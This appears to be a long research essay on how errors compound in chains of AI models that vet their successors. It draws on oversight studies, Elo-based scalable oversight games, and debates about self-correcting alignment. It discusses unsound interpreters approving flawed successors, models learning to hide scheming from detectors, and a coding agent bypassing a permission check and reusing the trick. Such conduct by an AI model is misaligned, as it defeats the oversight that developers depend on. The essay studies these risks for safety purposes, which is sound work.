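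Tests of AI agents suggest that multiplying the success rates of separate steps can greatly underestimate success on a long job. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models jobs that required a series of requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. It tested each subtask alone and then in chains of up to 20. The product of the separate success rates predicted the result almost perfectly for two subtasks. For 20, it predicted that 41.4% of attempts would succeed, but 74.4% did. The gap was similar for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 72.7% of its longest jobs against a prediction of about 35%.

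Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the 33-point gap. They graded only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could pass without getting everything right. Success was also correlated, since a model that coped with the early parts of a simulated setting usually coped with the later parts. Only the correlation is relevant to a chain of interpreters, because under premise 2 every link counts. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so the gap is probably an overestimate of how much correlation would help.

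Predictions that assume a constant failure rate per step can also be too optimistic. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was larger than a constant failure rate predicts. One model, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks but 11% of very long ones, so the long tasks seem to have been harder from the start. The paper attributes the larger drop to agents, which tend to persist in a mistake once they have made it. This can't fully explain the drop if success requires every step to be right, because the attempt has then already failed at the first mistake.

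The same could happen in a chain of interpreters. If interpreters improve more slowly than models become harder to read, failure rates measured on the first few links will underestimate the rates on later ones.

### Limits that hold without independence

There is a bound that avoids most of this difficulty. The accumulated error can never be more than the sum of the per-link failure rates:

accumulated error ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

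The bound holds because a failed chain must have a first failure at some link, and the chance of a first failure at link k is at most p_k. In the example, the bound is ten times 5%, or 50%, compared with the exact 40.1%. At low rates the two are almost equal. If every link's failure rate is below 0.1%, the chance that a ten-link chain fails is below 1%, however the failures are related. The bound also holds if p_k is how often link k fails across many chains, whether or not earlier links held. If the testers underestimate the rates, they will underestimate the bound too.

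The sum also shows a gap in premise 1. Today's interpreters can clearly fail, but the fact that every link can fail is not enough to show that a long chain almost certainly will. If the failure rate started at 5% and halved at every link, the sum would stay below 10% however long the chain became. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), a study of language models answering questions in several steps, goes too far when it concludes that a chain structure "guarantees" catastrophic amplification of small errors. That conclusion requires the extra assumption that failure rates stay above some minimum, or at least do not shrink quickly. The assumption seems likely to hold in a chain of interpreters, since rates would shrink only if interpreters improved faster than the models they examine became harder to read.

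The accumulated error is smaller when failures tend to occur together. Suppose there are many possible ten-link chains, and each link fails in 5% of them. If the failures are independent, 40.1% of the chains have at least one failure. If the same 5% of chains fail at every link, only 5% have a failure. If no chain has more than one failure, 50% have one. The failure rate at each link is the same in all three cases, so testing the links separately could not distinguish them.

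Engineers know this from machines. According to PTC's *Product Rule*, a support page from an engineering software company, two parts that are both essential and always fail together are as reliable as one part alone. The product rule would make them less reliable than that. (For a part and its backup the effect is the reverse, because a backup that fails at the same moment is useless.)

In a less extreme case, half of all developers run chains with a 1% failure rate per link and the other half run chains with a 9% rate. The average is still 5%, but over ten links 9.6% of the first group's chains and 61.1% of the second group's fail, which averages to 35.3%. Ord describes the same effect in data on people. Their success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, possibly because the figures combine people of different ability.

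In this mixture, most of the chains that survive ten links are good, so their failure rate at the eleventh link is only 3.4%. But nobody could use this to become more confident in a particular chain, because the failures are undetected. A chain that failed at link 3 looks the same as one that has held.

### Failed once or unsound now

Premise 2 combines the question of whether the chain has ever failed with the question of whether the current model is unsound. We can answer only the first question from the accumulated error.

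Suppose M4 is unsound and passes every model. M5 then gets no real examination, but it might be sound anyway, because in the example 80% of new models are. If M5 is sound, it can examine M6 as well as any other sound interpreter could, even though the chain has failed.

The gap between the two answers depends on how an unsound interpreter affects its successors. At one extreme, its only influence is that it passes every model it examines. The next model then has a 5% chance of being unsound if its examiner is sound, and a 20% chance if its examiner is not. Under these assumptions, the chance that the current model is unsound rises to 5.9% within a few links and stays there. The chance that the chain has failed at some point reaches 40.1% after ten links and keeps rising towards 100%.

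At the other extreme, an unsound interpreter makes sure that all its successors are unsound, which it could do by rejecting every sound candidate until the developers happened to offer an unsound one. The current model is then unsound if the chain has ever failed, so both figures are 40.1%. Whether real chains would be closer to 5.9% or to 40.1% depends on how errors pass from one model to the next, and on whether a later model can correct them. Premise 3 rules out correction, which is reasonable for the simplest kind of chain, where M5 examines M6 and has no reason to look back at M4.

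The lower figure is less reassuring than it seems. If M5 is sound although M4 was not, that is luck, because M4's approval was no evidence of M5's soundness. Anyone who knew that M4 was unsound would give M5 the same 80% chance of being sound as an unexamined model.

A single failure can also do lasting harm. An unsound M4 could sabotage other work while people trusted it, and a sound M5 would not reverse the damage. Engels and colleagues assume this in their half-life formula, where one failure of oversight means permanent loss of control. If one failure can do permanent damage, the accumulated error is the figure that matters, even if every later model is sound.

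Wang and colleagues separate the two questions in a small model of an agent. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of all runs are still going after 100 steps, but only about 5% of all runs are clean. The other surviving runs contain an error that has not yet caused a failure. A chain of interpreters could likewise carry an error for several links before anything visibly went wrong.

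### Reports relayed back

Errors accumulate differently when models pass a report back to people. Suppose ten models in turn relay the answer to a yes/no question about the newest model, and each has a 5% chance of reversing it. The chance that no model reverses it is 59.9%, the same as the chance that ten links hold. But people receive the correct answer 67% of the time, because a second reversal cancels the first.

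Laplace's *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820) contains the general formula, for a fact that passes from witness to witness. If yes and no are equally likely to begin with, and each of r witnesses passes the answer on correctly with probability p, then

probability that the final answer is correct = ½ + ½ × (2p − 1)^r

With p at 95%, the bracket is 0.9. Ten relays give 67%, 20 give 56% and 50 give 50.3%. The result approaches a coin toss, which is the worst possible outcome for a yes/no report because people could do equally well by guessing. In 1952 John von Neumann considered the same problem in electrical circuits. According to *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (Yang, 2024), he had noticed that if the components of a standard circuit sometimes fail, its chance of giving a wrong output approaches one half as the circuit gets deeper.

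The chance that the final answer is correct depends heavily on the number of possible answers. In his essay, Laplace considered a report that passes through 20 witnesses, each reliable nine times out of ten, and concluded that its probability falls below one in eight. This calculation multiplies the 20 reliabilities together. His later formula shows that it applies when there are very many possible answers, because a second mistake then almost never restores the right one. For a yes/no question, the same 20 witnesses would leave a 50.6% chance of a correct answer.

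A model in the middle of the relay can't restore information missing from the report it receives, however capable it is. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the truth about the newest model, Y the report that the middle model receives and Z the report it sends on. If the middle model learns about X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, compares information to a physical quantity that "can be destroyed but not created".

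Sun also proves a stronger version that limits how much information survives. If a relay reverses a yes/no answer 5% of the time, at most 81% of the information gets through. After ten such relays, at most 12% can be left, and in this example the actual figure is about 9%. A relay might make a garbled report more fluent, but it cannot tell a reversed "yes" from a genuine one.

The theorem applies only while the relay has no other source of information. If M2 could test the newest model itself, it might notice that the report was wrong. In the forward chain, each interpreter gathers new evidence by examining the next model directly, so the theorem doesn't limit the forward chain.

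In practice, the loss matters for explanations rather than bare verdicts, since people can read "pass" or "fail" without ten models relaying it. Explanations can go wrong in so many ways that a later mistake will rarely undo an earlier one. Laplace's formula then reduces to multiplying the chances that each step is accurate. With a 5% chance of a serious distortion at each step, an explanation has about a 60% chance of going through ten restatements without one.

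## Many short links or a few long ones

The calculations so far use the same failure rate per link however many links the chain has. In practice, the rate should depend on how much more capable each model is than its examiner, which developers can choose. If M2 is only slightly more capable than M1, M1 will probably miss less, but the developers will need more links to reach the same final model. In the ten-link example, replacing each link with two half-sized ones lowers the accumulated error only if the failure rate per link falls from 5% to below about 2.5%.

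Engels and colleagues presented the most detailed study of this trade-off at NeurIPS 2025. They asked how many steps to a given target would give the weaker overseers, called Guards, the best chance of beating the stronger model they oversee, called Houdini, at every step.

### A rating for each role

The ratings come from chess, where players have Elo scores. Two players with equal scores have even chances, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by ten. A player 400 points ahead should therefore win about 91% of the time, and one 800 points ahead about 99%. For oversight, the formula is

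chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Every model has two ratings in each game, because a model that is good at hiding things may be bad at finding them. Engels and colleagues had the models play both roles against one another and chose the ratings that best fitted the results.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected a graph with three straight parts. The line would be flat below some minimum ability, because a model that can't play at all gains nothing from being slightly cleverer. Skill would then rise steadily with general ability until the model played as well as anyone can, and the line would go flat again. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning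 strategy. Only the sloping part matters for a chain of oversight steps.

### Splitting an 800-point gap

Suppose both slopes are 1, so a model that gains 100 points of general ability also gains 100 points in each role. The target's general ability is 800 points above the first Guard's, and this difference is the general gap. The domain gap, which compares their skill in the game, is 0 because the target is as good at playing Houdini as the first Guard is at playing Guard.

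With a single step, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. The developers could instead add a model halfway between the Guard and the target. As a Houdini, this model is 400 points weaker than the target, so the first Guard beats it 91% of the time. It then becomes the Guard for the final step. Because it is 400 points better in that role than the first Guard was, it also has a 91% chance of winning. The chance of winning both contests is 83%.

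For n equal steps, the chance of winning them all is (1 + 10^(−2 + 2/n))^(−n).

| Steps | General gap per step | Chance of failure at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 9.1% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 2.5% | 88% |
| 10 | 80 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 50 | 16 | 1.1% | 58% |

Five steps are best. Adding more makes each step only slightly safer, because the failure rate per step can't fall below about 1%. A Guard loses that often to a Houdini of equal general ability, and a chain of fifty steps runs that risk fifty times.

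When Guards have a large advantage at equal ability, as in this case, the best number of steps is roughly the general gap × ln 10 / 400, which is 4.6 here. This makes the best step about 174 points long, whatever the size of the general gap. A step of that length has about 2.7 times the odds of failure of a step with no gap.

### When one step is best

Suppose the domain gap is 800 as well. A Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are then evenly matched, so the Guard's chance of winning even a tiny step is close to 50%. The Guards' chance of winning every step is 0.99% with one step, 0.83% with two and 0.19% with five.

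One step is always best when the two gaps are equal. Let x be the odds against the Guard in each of n equal steps. The Guard's chance of winning all of them is 1/(1 + x)^n. In a single step across the whole gap, the odds against the Guard are x^n, so its chance of winning is 1/(1 + x^n). Multiplying out (1 + x)^n gives 1 + x^n plus other positive terms, so the Guard is less likely to win all n steps than the single step.

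In Engels and colleagues' simulations, one step was also best when the Houdini had the advantage at equal ability. Short links therefore help only if an examiner can usually catch an adversary as capable as itself. An interpreter might have that advantage, because it can inspect the other model's activations and repeat its experiments any number of times, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Estimates from four games

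Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games and used them to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a target 400 points above the first Guard. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the Guards the best chance.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
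| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of six players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a Houdini has hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, though much higher than the other results, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues add in a forum post about the work that success falls quickly towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points. They compare this with the standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

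The best number of steps depends on the slopes. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where Guards gain more from general ability, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one is best when the target is very capable.

These estimates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step as if they were independent. It also extrapolates beyond the data. The 14 models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The figures assume that the fitted lines continue straight past the strongest model, a version of GPT-4o that is now long out of date.

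The slopes may not measure concealment either. More capable Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Guards were just as likely to spot a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. A model that already programs well has little room to improve at writing working backdoors, so the line could flatten. It could also become steeper if later models learn to hide their backdoors better.

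In all four games the Houdini is trying to win, so the estimates apply to a chain in which every new model is unsound. If only one in five were unsound, as in the ten-link example, the chance of success across the 800-point gap would be 90% with one step and almost 98% with five. Five steps would still be best, but choosing the wrong number of steps would matter less.

### Later work

No direct replication appears to have been published. The most relevant challenge is *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), in which ten models played 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia. A detective knows which player is the mafioso, and a villager has to decide which of the two to believe. Larger models had no consistent advantage. As the villager, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

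This is a problem for any calculation that uses a single scale of general ability. If skill at detection varies so much between models, M4 could be more capable than M3 overall but worse at examining M5. Developers would then have to test each model's skill as an interpreter directly, rather than infer it from general ability.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, try to control a single step more tightly. They use several weak overseers to restrain a stronger agent, and make the system more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each safe one. On programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, this kept the rate of bad outcomes close to a limit set in advance. But the method works only if somebody notices the bad outcomes. When M1 wrongly passes M2, nobody notices, so the next verdict is no more cautious.

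### What would set the best length for interpreters

The best link length depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as the ability gap shrinks. The table shows four possibilities, all with the running example's 5% failure rate at ten links. Every chain ends at the same final model.

| How the failure rate per link changes with the ability gap | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links | 40 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
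| It stays at 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 87.1% |
| It is proportional to the gap | 41.0% | 40.1% | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| It is proportional to the square of the gap | 67.2% | 40.1% | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 percentage point is fixed, the other 4 are proportional to the square of the gap | 60.6% | 40.1% | 33.2% | 39.5% |

If the failure rate at each link rises with the square of the gap and has no fixed part, developers can make the accumulated error as small as they like by adding links. With even a small fixed part, they can't. In the last row, where the fixed part is one percentage point, 20 links are best and the accumulated error never falls much below a third. If 20% of new models are unsound at every link, that percentage point corresponds to an interpreter that misses 5% of disqualifying mechanisms even in models no stronger than itself.

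### How fast the miss rate rises

Researchers have measured this for models that check answers, but not for interpreters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems with known answers. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong maths solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

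*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct.

A steep rise in the miss rate is a reason to prefer short links, but an examiner that already misses 83% of errors can't get much worse. Developers might gain little by shortening such a link slightly, and might have to shorten it a lot to make the miss rate tolerable. These errors are also honest mistakes in written solutions, whereas an unsound model might be hiding its flaw on purpose, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily have neater internals.

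A better test would plant the same mechanisms in models of several strengths and have interpreters of several strengths look for them. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built would be a start, since AI auditors can repeat the search as often as researchers like. But all 56 come from the same original model, so researchers would also have to plant the flaws in weaker and stronger models.

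### What remains when the gap is tiny

The fixed part of the miss rate currently looks large. The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was more capable than the models it examined, but it failed in 42% of runs even with its best tool. If interpreters missed that share of disqualifying mechanisms and a fifth of new models were unsound, each link would fail 8.4% of the time however short it was, compared with 5% in the running example. Better tools could lower the failure rate per link.

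Models also have particular trouble catching their own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Among the models trained to follow instructions, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models improved least when they checked their own answers.

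A partly innocent explanation is that many of the errors a second check could catch had probably gone already, since Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models. The model still can't detect the errors that remain. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, has a useful design for separating the possible causes. It compares how readily a model accepts its own wrong answers with how readily it accepts those of other models, after allowing for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each model's errors are.

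This creates a dilemma for interpreters, because the models that share the most blind spots may also be the best at interpreting each other. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, and two close relatives scored 77. Qwen3-8B, from another family, scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations.

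The differences were greater on whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. The score here was the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity, times 100. The copy scored 50, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 34 at best. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting what it would do next than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger.

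Shortening the links will usually make the examiner and the examined model more alike, since a slightly stronger model is often the next version of the same one. The examiner may then describe ordinary features better but miss more where both models have the same flaw. Developers could instead choose an examiner of similar ability from a different family, but it will read the model less well.

Shorter links also require more new models, and each has its own chance of being unsound. If smaller improvements are less likely to introduce a disqualifying mechanism, the 20% in the example will fall as the gap shrinks. If the danger comes mostly from training a new model at all, the 20% will stay the same and the developers will face that risk more often.

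One experiment has compared short and long steps with real chains of models, though the models taught one another instead of verifying one another. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to solve maths problems. That model then taught larger ones by scoring each word they wrote. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7% on a maths test when the small model taught it directly, and 76.8% when the teaching passed through three models of intermediate size.

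Every chain did slightly worse than direct teaching, even though the intermediate teachers were better at maths than the first one. The differences were only one to three percentage points, and each result came from a single run. Teaching also differs from verification, because a student can surpass a poor teacher, but wrongly passing a model doesn't make it any sounder. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that intermediate models helped with chess puzzles, so the effect of an extra step may depend on the task.

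## Whether later models inherit, worsen or correct an error

The accumulated error of 40.1% after ten links assumes that nobody ever finds and undoes a failure. A real chain might do better, because a later interpreter could notice that something had gone wrong. It might also do worse if a slightly flawed interpreter lets through models with bigger flaws than its own.

### Errors that come in degrees

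M2 might mislabel slightly more features than M1, and M3 slightly more than M2, without any of them having a disqualifying mechanism. Let e(k) be the size of such an error after k links, for example the share of a model's explanations that are false. The simplest model of how it changes is

e(k+1) = a × e(k) + d

Here d is the new error that each link adds, and a is the proportion of the existing error that carries over to the next model. Later models correct part of the error if a is below 1 and make it worse if a is above 1. The table assumes that M1 has no error and that each link adds one percentage point.

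| a | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | Keeps growing |
| 1.05 | 5.5% | 12.6% | 33.1% | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 7.4% | 26.0% | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

With a at 0.8, the error never exceeds 5%, because at 5% each link removes a fifth of the error, or one percentage point, and adds one percentage point back. The general formula for the limit is d / (1 − a). With a at 1.2, the calculated error passes 100% at the seventeenth link. A share can't exceed 100%, so the mathematical model is no longer realistic by then, but the interpreter would have become useless well before that.

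It would be hard to tell from the first few links which row a real chain is in. After five links, the error is 4.5% if a is 0.95 and 5.5% if a is 1.05. Interpretability experts can't measure false explanations precisely enough to detect that difference, since the three in the DECODE study disagreed by six percentage points about how many features were well-explained. Yet the error never exceeds 20% if a is 0.95, and reaches 100% by link 37 if a is 1.05.

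### Adding repair to the running example

A disqualifying mechanism is either there or not, so what matters is the chance u(k) that the current model is unsound after k links. Take the running example, with its 5% failure rate per link, and assume the worse of the two extremes from earlier, in which an unsound interpreter makes sure that all its successors are unsound. Now add a repair rate of 20%. At each link there is a one-in-five chance that somebody discovers the earlier failure and replaces the unsound models, so that the next interpreter is sound. Then

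u(k+1) = 0.8 × u(k) + 0.05 × (1 − u(k)) = 0.75 × u(k) + 0.05

This is the drift equation again, with a at 0.75 and d at 5%. The chance that the current model is unsound is 18.9% after ten links and levels off at 20%. The chance that the chain has failed at some point in those ten links is still 40.1%, because a repair can only come after a failure.

| Repair rate | Current model unsound after 10 links | In the long run | Average length of an unsound stretch |
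|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.1% | 100% | Permanent |
| 5% | 32.6% | 50% | 20 links |
| 10% | 26.8% | 33.3% | 10 links |
| 20% | 18.9% | 20% | 5 links |
| 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2 links |

Even a modest repair rate therefore makes a large difference to a long chain. But at a repair rate of 20%, a run of unsound models still lasts five links on average. If a developer adds a link every six months, people will trust unsound models with other work for an average of two and a half years.

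People could correct an error by auditing models themselves. Within the chain, the obvious candidate is a later interpreter that re-examines earlier models. M7 should find M4 easier to interpret than M3 did, because M7 is more capable than M4 and M3 was less capable. For automated interpretability in general, Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators repeat earlier analyses whenever the method improves.

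M7's chance of catching the problem when it looks back depends on whether it has inherited M4's flaw. If M7 is free of the flaw and finds 75% of disqualifying mechanisms, as interpreters do in the running example, the chance is 75%. If M4's flaw was a tendency to overlook a certain kind of circuit, and M7 has the same tendency, the chance could be close to zero. A repair rate of 20% would then require M7 to be free of the flaw about 27% of the time. A chain can therefore correct itself only to the extent that later models don't inherit the error.

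### The ball in the bowl

AI safety researcher Josh Clymer has made the best-known argument that such a chain would correct itself. In the plan he defends, people hand safety research over to AI agents, which build and vet slightly more capable successors that repeat the process. In 2025 he answered the objection that errors would compound by comparing alignment to a ball resting in a bowl. Each new generation nudges the ball. If the nudge is small, the agents find and fix whatever broke and the ball rolls back to the centre, but a nudge that is too hard pushes it out of the bowl.

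In the drift equation, a is below 1 inside the bowl and above 1 outside it. Suppose a is 0.8 while the error is below 6%, and 1.2 above that. Ordinary links, which each add one percentage point, will never push the error past 6%. But after ten of them the error is about 4.5%, and a single bad link that adds three points would take it to 6.6%. Ten ordinary links later, it would be 67%. The error had been levelling off before the bad link, so the chain's record would not have revealed the danger.

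*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) describes how AI agents might correct their errors. The agents could split into a varied population whose members go wrong at different times. They would monitor one another's behaviour, use tools such as lie detectors, and fix any problems they found or report them to people. Clymer offers this only as an example and expects more capable agents would think of better methods. He has also said he doesn't know whether his comparison of this correction to a ball being pulled back in a bowl is accurate.

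There is a little informal evidence for this kind of mutual policing. Clymer, replying on a forum as joshc, writes that in his experience, models that rarely scheme will usually report each other. This is encouraging for mild or occasional flaws, but less relevant to an interpreter that consistently misreports its successors and might be the only model examining them.

Part of Clymer's case is an argument by induction. If the agents preserve their own safety as well as people would at one stage, and this includes preserving their ability to do so at the next, they will keep doing so at every later stage. A proof by induction requires every step to be certain. If each step is only very likely to hold, the probabilities multiply, and confidence in the conclusion shrinks with every step. The bowl is meant to avoid this, because a step that goes slightly wrong needn't ruin the ones after it.

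His claim is also a comparison, because he argues that capable and trustworthy agents would manage the risks at least as well as human overseers, who make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of alarms too. That could be true even if both would eventually fail. The comparison may be enough to decide whether to replace human overseers, but deciding whether to trust M11 requires knowing how likely it is to be unsound.

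Other critics suspected that Clymer had divided one large leap in capability into many small ones without making the total any safer. Posting as joshc, he replied that more capable generations do more work but also check it more, so no generation has to vet a successor vastly more capable than itself. If he is right, the failure rate per link might not rise along the chain. But even at a constant rate, failures accumulate over many links. The error would level off only if the extra checking also uncovered earlier mistakes.

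### The Basin of Good Deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a similar hope in more detail. It describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a state in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems would not need to be perfect, because each generation would improve on the last. The idea extends an older one, that an AI system which accepts correction would help people make it accept correction more reliably.

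The post expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but uncertainty about exactly how it would work, and says it might be very hard to get into. If the first systems are good enough, the post puts the chance that they and their successors manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, even with only a month or so of lead over outside threats such as rival AI projects.

That estimate can't be applied to a chain of interpreters, because the post mostly assumes that someone has already ensured the first systems are not schemers, meaning systems that hide their real aims. It also sets aside other problems that would make tests of behaviour misleading. A chain of interpreters exists largely to detect such problems, so the estimate describes what happens after the hardest part of the interpreters' job has gone well.

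The equations leave out the effort that correction takes. Redwood Research calls the share of research effort needed to stay in the basin a "tax", which might be negligible or might be ten times the effort put into making the systems more capable. Since rivals would also be advancing, a chain that could correct itself given enough time might not get that time. The systems may also struggle to tell how well they are doing, so they might put too little effort into correction without knowing it. In the running example, a developer in a hurry might cut the time spent looking back at earlier models, and the repair rate would fall just as new links were arriving faster.

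### Objections to self-correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that Clymer's plan would get past its first step. Clymer had illustrated the plan with an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months and then creates a simulation of him working for six months, and so on. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think anyone could train a model to simulate him without the model becoming dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default, and said most of the work left for people was preventing it in the early generations.

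The repair model makes this objection look weaker than it is. If M1 were unsound, the chance that the current model is unsound after ten links would be 24.5%, only slightly more than the 18.9% for a sound M1. But the repair model assumes a 20% repair rate at each link, regardless of which model does the examining. If only models that M1 and its successors approved can make repairs, an unsound M1 could reduce the repair rate to zero and keep it there.

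Clymer attributes a related worry to Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they can't do it themselves, so they may reward work that only looks right. Clymer proposes training agents on how they weigh evidence, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, and then relying on them to weigh evidence the same way on harder questions. One critic objected that agents trained this way would have messy, half-formed goals, and that a group of them correcting one another would be "absolute chaos". Clymer replied that human institutions are messy too, yet governments eventually deal with corrupt companies. The critic responded that most groups of people who set out to solve alignment would at some point decide to do something else.

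Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, asked what developers should do once they detect a model scheming. If they train the model until the detector stops flagging it, they may have removed the scheming or only taught the model to hide it, and they mostly won't know which. This is a serious problem for any estimate of the repair rate, because hidden flaws would be counted as repaired.

In the running example, 20 out of 100 new models are unsound, and the interpreter catches 15 of them and misses five. Suppose the developers retrain the 15 until the interpreter no longer flags them, and in half the cases this only hides the flaw. Then 12.5 unsound models pass instead of five. The failure rate per link rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the accumulated error after ten links rises from 40.1% to 73.7%.

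Clymer suggested holding back a second detector to test whether training against the first had worked. Another participant preferred to discard the flagged model and train a new one by a different method. In the example, that would keep the failure rate close to 5%. Discarding models is probably the better policy, but developers who discarded enough of them would still end up selecting for flaws that their detectors can't see, though more slowly.

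Another objection was that combining safe parts doesn't necessarily produce a safe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this for outcomes that require several capabilities at once. For example, one model might know a password and another might have access to the server, so they could break in together but not alone. Interpretability has the same difficulty, because someone can understand every part of a computer, from its transistors to the program that trains a network, and still not understand the trained network.

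The objection matters most for plans like Clymer's, which may combine many agents into one system. It applies less to a chain of interpreters if each one examines a whole model and works alone. But if M5 also uses M4's tools and saved notes, M4 should examine M5 together with them, because the notes might make an otherwise sound model unsound.

### A counterargument from Clymer himself

Clymer also explores the opposite case with Westover and Khandelwal in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025). Their hypothesis is that when developers' tests are fixed and unreliable, an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every step. They don't think this always holds, but they consider it a key reason why aligning powerful systems could be difficult.

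A test that stays fixed keeps removing the flaws it can detect and leaving the ones it can't, so the undetectable ones build up. Suppose that in the running example no later check can detect one failure in ten, while the other nine still have a repair rate of 20%. After ten links, the chance that the current model is unsound is 21%, close to the 18.9% without undetectable failures. It reaches 34% after 50 links and eventually approaches 100%, though for a long time the error would appear to have levelled off.

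The bowl and the drift hypothesis are compatible because they make different assumptions about the tests. In Clymer's optimistic picture, the agents keep improving the tests, so M7 might detect a flaw that M4 could not. That depends on whether the tests start to catch the kinds of flaws they used to miss, or mainly get better at catching the kinds they already caught.

### How a flaw might pass from one interpreter to the next

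Barez and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models that later serve as interpreters. If the first interpreter has a bias, this loop may reinforce it, and scores may rise without anyone understanding the models better. Suppose M1 tends to describe deceptive features as ordinary role-play. Developers who use M1's descriptions to decide which parts of M2 to retrain then leave those features alone. If they later grade M2's own descriptions by how well they match M1's, M2 learns to mislabel such features too.

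Barez and colleagues also point out that a model that writes explanations can repeat a systematic error across every feature it analyses without investigating the cause. They present both points as risks and do not measure how often either happens.

The same loop can change the standard by which developers choose models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to improve themselves, calls this evaluator drift. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it has already approved, they may reinforce its blind spots in each round. A fixed but biased evaluator can do similar damage by repeatedly favouring the wrong candidates.

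Gong and colleagues illustrate inheritance with a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The harm ends with that task unless the agent saves the trick as a reusable skill. If the skill earns high scores, the agent will use it in later tasks, and a model trained on records of those tasks may learn it. An interpreter could acquire a bad shortcut in the same way, for example by saving a search procedure that skips rarely active features. M5 might then use M4's procedure because it is fast and has never produced a false alarm.

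Most of the experiments in the survey were not designed to follow flaws through several generations, and Gong and colleagues caution that the safety studies they cite don't necessarily show risks accumulating. They also warn that two models can share a flaw without one having inherited it from the other. If M5 and M6 miss the same circuit, M6 may have picked up the weakness from M5, or both may have learned it separately from the same training data.

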